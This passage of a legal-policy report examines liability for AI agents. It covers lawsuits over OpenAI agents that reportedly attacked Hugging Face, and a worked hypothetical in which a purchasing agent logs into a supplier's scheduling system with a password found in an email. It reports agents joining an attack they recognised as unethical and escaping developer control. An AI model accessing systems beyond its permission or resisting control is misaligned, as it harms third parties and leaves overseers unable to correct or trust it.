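On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Because the ruling depends heavily on how Comet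 works, different facts could lead to a different result. The same week, Amazon made the contract argument against Meta's agent Muse, in a popup telling Muse's users that an unauthorised agent breached terms they had accepted.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California's AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, applies to any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (statute quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

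Under AB 316, a developer can't argue that it isn't responsible because the agent did it, but the law doesn't give plaintiffs a new claim. A plaintiff who sues for negligence must still prove carelessness, causation and a loss that the law compensates, and one who sues under a computer-crime statute must prove whatever knowledge or intent it requires. A defendant can still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. For example, a developer could argue that it tested the agent carefully, that nobody could have expected the behaviour, or that the deployer switched off a safeguard.

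AB 316 may change little in practice, since Air Canada lost a similar argument without any such law. It should at least save plaintiffs the expense of fighting that argument. The harder disputes will probably be about foreseeability, because the law still lets a defendant use much of the same evidence about an agent's surprising behaviour to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

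*LASST v. OpenAI* is an early test of AB 316. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), an advocacy group, filed the case on September 29. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-access law, which covers a defendant that knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes" access to it. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant". *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group seeks no damages, but wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering systems without authorisation. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

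LASST must first show that it has the right to sue. The computer-access law lets the owner of the affected system sue, but Hugging Face isn't a party to the case. LASST has therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge business practices that violate other laws if they have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. In 2023, the state's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss for an organisation that spent resources protecting its existing mission, as long as the spending wasn't for the lawsuit itself.

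AB 316 may also be hard to apply here, because it refers to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff". OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed Hugging Face, and that LASST chose to spend its own money.

If the case goes ahead, LASST will have to prove knowledge. It alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The warnings in May and June support that allegation. But OpenAI says it realized its agents were involved in the Hugging Face attack only after the attack had ended. The court may therefore have to decide whether knowing that agents were misbehaving is enough, or whether OpenAI had to know that they were entering someone else's servers, a question AB 316 doesn't settle.

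California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on November 16. He doesn't have to show that his office lost money, and much of his case concerns what OpenAI's managers did and said. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes two main theories. One is that OpenAI created a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with rights everyone shares, such as public health or safety. The other is that OpenAI deceived the public with its promises about safety. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he challenges.

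The deception theory almost entirely avoids the question of an agent's intent. The state would compare OpenAI's public statements with the company's records and wouldn't need to prove who "accessed" Hugging Face. Getting those records may be difficult. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

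| Case | Stage | What a court has decided | What it hasn't decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Final decision, February 2024 | The airline must pay for its chatbot's false statement | Anything binding on other courts |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Preliminary orders, 2024 and 2025 | A vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the allegations are true | Whether the software discriminated |
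| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Injunction vacated August 2026, amended complaint September 2026 | On these facts, the user and not Perplexity accesses Amazon | Contract and tort claims |
| *LASST v. OpenAI* | Complaint, September 2026 | Nothing on liability | Whether LASST can sue, and what OpenAI knew |
| *California v. OpenAI* | Complaint, November 2026 | Nothing on liability | Whether OpenAI deceived the public or created a nuisance |

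Neither suit against OpenAI would compensate Hugging Face, even if the plaintiffs won everything they asked for.

### The EU's new product-liability rules

The EU has changed its law more than the United States has. Member states must put a revised Product Liability Directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it will apply to products that come onto the market after that date. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity.

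The claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires, and courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. A manufacturer is also responsible for defects introduced by updates under its control. It may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence.

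The rules on evidence may matter most for agents. Suppose a homeowner buys an agent to manage energy use. It turns off the heating in January, and a pipe bursts.

1. The homeowner presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the thermostat's history and a plumber's report.
2. The court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's log. It must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.
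3. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It also does so after an obvious malfunction, or if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, causation or both, provided the homeowner shows that what the court is presuming is likely.
5. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

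The homeowner might also have a claim against the model's developer, because the directive covers makers of defective components. A company that only uses an agent is not liable under the directive, but one that substantially modifies it outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer.

The directive's biggest limits are on who can claim and for what. Only individuals can claim compensation, though someone else can sue on their behalf. They can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work. Purely financial loss, discrimination and invasions of privacy don't qualify by themselves. Hugging Face couldn't claim under the directive, and neither could a supplier whose payment went missing.

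The European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped with some of those cases. For claims based on fault, it would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that member states and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree. Businesses harmed by agents must therefore rely on contracts and national liability rules.

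### A purchasing agent breaks into a supplier's system

Suppose a clerk at the manufacturer tells the purchasing agent to make sure 500 brackets arrive by Friday. The supplier's website promises delivery the following Wednesday. The agent finds an old email containing a supplier employee's password for the supplier's production-scheduling system, logs in, and moves the manufacturer's order to the front. The supplier spends $12,000 investigating the intrusion and restoring the schedule, and owes other customers $45,000 in penalties for late deliveries. Both companies are in California.

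| Defendant | Most promising claim | Evidence the supplier needs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (deployer) | Breach of the supplier's terms of use | The accepted terms, server records tying the login to the agent, and bills | Terms that don't cover the scheduling system, or that cap damages |
| Clerk (user) | Negligence | The clerk's instructions and any warnings or approval requests | An ordinary request for fast delivery may not be careless |
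| Vendor | Negligent design | Test results, earlier complaints, and the agent's instructions and version | Financial loss, and no contract with the supplier |
| Developer | Negligent training, testing or warnings | Internal tests and incident records about models using passwords they find | The same, plus causation through two other companies |

The supplier should start with the contract. If the manufacturer agreed to use only its own account, the supplier can win without proving that anyone intended the break-in or acted carelessly. The supplier would probably recover the $12,000 more easily than the $45,000, because contract law limits damages to losses that were reasonably foreseeable when the parties made the agreement. The supplier should look for evidence that the manufacturer knew about the penalties the supplier owed other customers.

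If the supplier sued the manufacturer for negligence, the court would examine how the manufacturer had set up the agent. The supplier would want to know whether the agent could use a browser without restriction, whether anyone had told it not to use passwords it found, and whether the vendor had warned about this behaviour. The manufacturer holds most of that evidence, but the supplier could demand it during the lawsuit. AB 316 would stop the manufacturer from arguing in its defence that the agent acted alone. The manufacturer could still argue that it took reasonable precautions, or that the supplier was careless to let one of its passwords circulate by email.

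The computer-crime claims are harder than they look. The agent plainly had no permission to enter the scheduling system, and the $12,000 exceeds the $5,000 loss that the federal act normally requires for a civil suit of this kind. But the penalties may not count towards that loss, since the act covers lost revenue and similar costs only if they result from an interruption of service. More importantly, the clerk did not intend the agent to enter the system, only to get brackets, whereas the users in Amazon's case had sent the assistant to Amazon.

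This could change if the log showed that the agent had asked, "Use the password in this email to change the delivery schedule?" and the clerk had clicked "approve". The supplier would then have strong evidence that a person knew about the access and wanted it. The manufacturer would also be responsible for its employee's conduct. A company whose agent never asks for approval would have less of this evidence against it, but the lack of an approval step could help prove negligence.

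The supplier has no contract with the vendor or the developer, so it would probably have to sue them for negligence and find an exception to the rule on financial losses. It could argue that altering the schedule damaged its property, but a court might not treat restored data as damaged property. To win against the developer, it would need to show that better training or a clearer warning would have prevented this break-in, even though the vendor chose the agent's tools and the manufacturer gave the agent its mailbox. If the supplier proved several of them negligent, California law would let it collect all of its financial damages from any one of them.

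More likely, the supplier would collect from the manufacturer, which would then seek payment from the vendor. If the manufacturer owed the full $57,000 and its contract with the vendor capped the vendor's liability at a year's fees of $24,000, the manufacturer would bear at least $33,000. The developer might pay nothing, even if its records showed that the model often used passwords it found.

In the EU, the supplier could not claim its $57,000 under the new directive, because it is a company and its losses are financial. If the agent had also corrupted an employee's family photographs stored on the same server, the agent's vendor could be liable to the employee for the cost of recovering them.

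## How could the law assign responsibility better?

Under current law, the manufacturer would probably bear most of the loss in the bracket case, regardless of what the developer knew about its model. Most reform proposals would either spare victims from having to prove carelessness or intent, or impose requirements on the agent itself.

### Strict liability for severe harm

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to dangerous activities such as blasting. Liu reported that Paul Ohm urged Congress in September to extend it to AI agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Ohm would hold deployers liable as well as developers, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. He also suggested letting victims of an agent's cyberattack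 sue both under the federal anti-hacking act.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would cover only developers of frontier models. They would be strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did $1 billion in property damage. If several developers contributed, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. The bill would also void contracts that make customers cover a developer's liability.

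The main objection to strict liability is that a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one, which could discourage useful products. The law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Supporters reply that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's lab. Strict liability also gives a company a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to demand. But the institute's thresholds are so high that the Hugging Face attack would almost certainly not have met them.

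Strict liability also can't make a company pay more than it has. In a 2024 article, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed adding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been catastrophes. Suppose a careless practice leads to one $1 trillion catastrophe for every 1,000 minor break-ins, and the developer could pay only $100 billion. To make up for the missing $900 billion, a court would add $900 million to the damages for each minor break-in.

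Nobody knows the true ratio, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Even a rough estimate might deter more than treating the uncollectable part of the loss as zero, but a $900 million award based on a guess would be hard to defend.

### The bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). That would end the argument over whether software is a product or a service. The Senate bill, *S. 2937* (2025), has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers.

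Hawley's newer bill with Senator Chris Murphy would amend the anti-hacking act. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, the bill would create both civil and criminal liability in two cases. An operator would be liable if it knew its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known its agent could hack, and had not put reasonable safeguards in place.

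Frontier developers test their models for hacking skills, so they would nearly always know when a model has them. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. The clerk who ordered the brackets would probably escape liability because the clerk had no idea that the agent would break in.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their agents cause (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate leaders are negotiating a broader bill (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

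| Proposal | Main change | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin, Hawley) | AI systems count as products | Introduced September 2025, then sent to the Judiciary Committee |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley, Murphy) | Developers and operators face liability for agents' hacking | Announced October 1, 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Third parties can sue developers more easily | Discussion draft, October 7, 2026 |
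| Senate negotiators' bill (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | Developers owe a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | In negotiation in September 2026, with no published text |

This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026), Democrats will then control both chambers. That may help the Democratic proposals, though Hawley, a Republican, is a sponsor of two of the four.

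### Objective standards in place of intent

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argued in 2024 that laws that depend on intent could let companies escape liability by acting through software, which has no intent. They proposed that courts apply objective standards to the people and companies behind an agent. A court could presume that those people and companies intended the foreseeable consequences, or ask whether they took reasonable care. In the bracket case, whatever the clerk intended, the court would ask whether a reasonable company would give an agent an urgent order, an unrestricted browser and a mailbox full of old passwords.

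This approach is harder to justify in criminal law, where the requirement to prove intent keeps people out of prison for accidents. The "should have known" test in Hawley and Murphy's bill could make a careless engineer a criminal. Congress could avoid this by using the objective test for damages and requiring proof of knowledge or intent for imprisonment.

Courts would also have to decide what counts as reasonable for an agent that makes fewer but stranger mistakes than a clerk. Sometimes the event itself is enough to infer fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court could do so when an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, without examining the vehicle's data. A court might make a similar inference if an agent logged in with someone else's password.

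### Agency law and agents that obey the law

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* uses the traditional law of agency to identify three problems: the agent knows things its principal doesn't, it has discretion, and it may not be loyal. A draft bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would similarly require agents to act transparently in a user's best interest.

Kolt acknowledges that the usual remedies may not work on agents whose decisions people can't interpret, and calls for new technical and legal infrastructure. Loyalty to the user also doesn't protect outsiders. A perfectly loyal purchasing agent might still break into a supplier's system to meet its user's deadline.

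Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues address this problem by proposing "law-following AI". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that AI agents would have to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve their principals. The proposal relies on an old assumption in agency law that human agents must obey the law whatever their principals want.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* argues that the law should place duties on AI agents themselves. The alternative is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, which could lead courts to overlook important differences between people and machines. Giving agents duties would also help victims use the rule that employers pay for their employees' wrongs, because an agent with no duties can't commit a wrong.

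Many laws are hard to apply to AI agents. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at an agent's speed and scale, and that concepts such as intent don't apply straightforwardly to AI. It concludes that the proposal needs technical work and possibly changes to the law. The technical problem may be harder than teaching agents the rules, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical and joined it anyway.

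An agent could have legal duties without becoming a legal person with rights and property, but some proposals go further. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider "electronic person" status for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be responsible for damage they caused. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have since argued that rights to own property and make contracts would give advanced AI systems a reason to cooperate with people.

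Giving agents legal personality could leave victims undercompensated, because an agent can pay only what it has. The manufacturer could give its purchasing agent $10,000, leaving the supplier to bear $47,000 of its $57,000 loss. A law could require each agent to carry enough insurance, but it could just as easily require the manufacturer to carry it. The Future of Life Institute's bill rejects legal personality and holds the companies responsible.

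### Dividing responsibility by control

A court could divide responsibility according to who controlled the part that failed. Lior's earlier work, summarised in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), identifies an AI agent's principal by involvement, supervisory power and the ability to control its actions directly. For the bracket case, the division might look like this:

| What failed | Who usually controls it | What a court would ask |
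|---|---|---|
| The model | Developer | Did the developer know that the model used passwords it found, and did it warn anyone? |
| The permissions | Deployer, within the vendor's options | Why could an agent that orders parts open any website? |
| The monitoring | Whoever receives the logs and can stop the agent | Who could have noticed the login in time? |

Lior told Axios that frontier developers are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to harm. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI controlled the model, the permissions and the monitoring, so it had no deployer to share responsibility with. When a customer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer controls neither the permissions nor the monitoring. The Future of Life Institute would still hold frontier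 developers strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after they release a model's weights.

### The same loss under two rules

Suppose the purchasing agent has a 10% chance each year of causing the $57,000 loss, an expected loss of $5,700 a year. The manufacturer can limit the agent's browser to approved websites for $1,000 a year, which alone cuts the chance to 4%. The developer can train the model not to use passwords it finds for $500 per customer a year, which alone cuts the chance to 5%. Both precautions together cut it to 2%. This example leaves aside the supplier's contract claim.

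Under a negligence rule, the supplier can probably prove that the manufacturer set up the agent carelessly, but not that the developer trained the model carelessly, so the manufacturer limits the browser and the developer does nothing. If only the developer is strictly liable, the developer improves the training, but the manufacturer has no reason to pay to limit the browser.

| Expected yearly cost | Negligence, with no proof against the developer | Strict liability for the developer alone |
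|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | $1,000 for the browser limit | $0 |
| Developer | $0 | $500 for training and $2,850 in damages |
| Supplier | $2,280 in losses | $0 |
| Total | $3,280 | $3,350 |

The totals are close, but different companies pay, and under each rule one precaution is not taken. Taking both precautions would cost $1,500 and leave $1,140 in expected losses, for a total of $2,640. A strictly liable developer could bring this about by offering the manufacturer a $1,000 discount to limit the browser, since the limit would save the developer $1,710 in expected damages. The developer would have to check that the manufacturer had done so, which is difficult when they deal through a vendor.

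Holding each company responsible for what it controls would also produce both precautions, as long as courts could see the developer's training records as well as the manufacturer's logs. Neither Ohm nor the Future of Life Institute would apply strict liability to a purely financial loss like this one, but the incentives would be similar in a case of physical injury.

### Can insurers hold companies to account?

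An insurer can charge a careless company more, refuse to cover it, or require precautions as a condition of coverage. To price a policy, it needs to know how much an agent could lose before anyone stopped it. AIUC, which has a commercial interest in this market, suggests measuring the value and speed of the transactions an agent can make, and how long the company would take to detect and reverse mistakes.

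The purchasing agent makes 200 payments a week of up to $5,000 each. If a manager checks them only on Fridays, the agent could misdirect $1 million before anyone notices. Checking every working day would cut that to about $200,000. An insurer could offer a lower premium for daily checks, or refuse to cover fraud if nobody had phoned the supplier to confirm a new bank account. Unlike a regulator, the insurer would lose its own money if it accepted a worthless precaution.

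Insurers have also been limiting their exposure. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies by using standard clauses from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms. W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes. Even without these clauses, the manufacturer might not be covered. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, and a cyber policy written for attacks on the manufacturer may not pay when its own agent attacks someone else.

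Rare losses are hard to price. As explained earlier, 3,000 tests without a failure are consistent with up to about 10 bad payments a year. If each costs $3,400, the expected yearly loss could be between almost nothing and about $35,000. That range is too wide for an insurer to set a sensible premium from those tests alone.

Correlated losses are a bigger problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $50,000 in a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer should expect about 10 claims a year, and the chance of more than 20 is below 0.2%. If all the companies use the same model and one bad update can affect them all, there may be a 1% chance of 1,000 claims at once. The expected loss is $500,000 either way, but in the second case the insurer could owe $50 million. AIUC recommends tracking how many institutions share a model, platform or data source.

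Some losses are too large for any insurer to cover. One model for handling them is US nuclear law, under which plant operators buy private insurance, contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, and have their total liability capped. A similar pool for frontier AI developers would give them a reason to watch one another's safety, but a cap would weaken that incentive because no developer would pay for harm above it.

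### Should passing an audit reduce liability?

In an ordinary negligence case, meeting an industry standard is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can still decide that the standard was too low. Lawmakers could give passing an audit more legal weight than that. If it were a complete defence, companies would look for the easiest auditor and use the shortage of rules for auditors to escape liability. But fewer companies would pay for an audit if passing it had no legal weight.

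A sensible compromise would be for courts to presume that a company took reasonable care if it passed an audit by a qualified, independent assessor. The victim could still try to prove otherwise. The presumption should apply only to the version of the agent and the risk that the assessor examined. A certificate based on tests with forged invoices wouldn't help the manufacturer in the bracket case, because nobody had tested whether the agent would use a password it found. Under strict liability, an audit wouldn't change who pays, though it could still prevent the harm or lower the insurance premium.

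Victims can often get audit reports through a US lawsuit, as the Capital One case showed. If an assessor warned the manufacturer in March that its agent used old passwords, and the manufacturer had done nothing by the June break-in, the report would be powerful evidence that the manufacturer knew of the danger. Without an audit, the supplier would have a weaker case. Companies may therefore ask assessors for narrower audits or for warnings by phone.

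Under US evidence rules, a victim generally can't use repairs made after an injury to prove that a company was careless, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. Lawmakers could extend this protection to an audit finding if the company fixed the problem by a set deadline. The supplier could still use the agent's logs and the original test results, so it would lose only the assessor's opinion. If the company ignored the finding, the supplier could use the whole report.

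This would encourage companies to fix the problems an audit found, but it wouldn't remove the temptation to skip the audit. Courts could reduce that temptation by treating the lack of any independent test as evidence of carelessness when an agent could do serious damage.

### The case for waiting

Courts have adapted old rules to new technology many times, and a statute written now could soon be out of date. Ohm himself praised the common law as "flexible and adaptable" in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Calo thinks negligence law can push AI companies towards better testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. Reason (2025) noted that, even before Congress acted, two lawsuits then pending over teenagers' suicides could clarify whether AI companies owe a duty of care.

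New rules would also burden small companies more than large ones. A large developer can pay for lawyers and insurance, while a startup with the same legal duties may have to leave the market. Limiting strict liability to the largest developers would reduce this problem, but customers and investors may still avoid a small company whose insurer won't cover its agents. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025), Republican witnesses at a 2025 House hearing made the related argument that state rules could stifle innovation.

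But courts can clarify the law only if cases reach a decision. Character.AI, the defendant in one of the lawsuits that Reason mentioned, agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself. Ohm also told senators that the country couldn't wait years for a complete system of AI rules.

The argument for waiting until court cases clarify the law is reasonable for misdirected payments and late brackets, because companies can rewrite their contracts after each dispute. It is much weaker for mass injury or an attack on a power grid, because courts would clarify the law only after a disaster that it should have prevented.

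### What could states still do?

Most US liability law is state law, so a federal ban on state AI rules could block many of these reforms. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order can't repeal them. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override some of them. Under that proposal, states could keep enforcing general laws, such as those against fraud, but couldn't penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. This restriction would protect a developer from state penalties if a criminal used its agent to attack a water utility. It presumably wouldn't protect OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, because no third party was using the agents.

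A bipartisan House draft from June would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Trahan, who later wrote the CLAIM Act, was one of the draft's two sponsors. Ordinary negligence claims would probably survive, because negligence law applies to everybody, but a state version of the Future of Life Institute's bill probably would not. California's ban on the autonomy defence would be harder to classify, since it covers those who use AI as well as those who develop it.

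The bill's exact wording could decide whether victims can still sue. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked many injury lawsuits. The Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws too, according to Stan. If the final bill neither preserves state damages claims nor lets victims sue under the new federal duty of care, an injured person could have fewer ways to recover damages than today.
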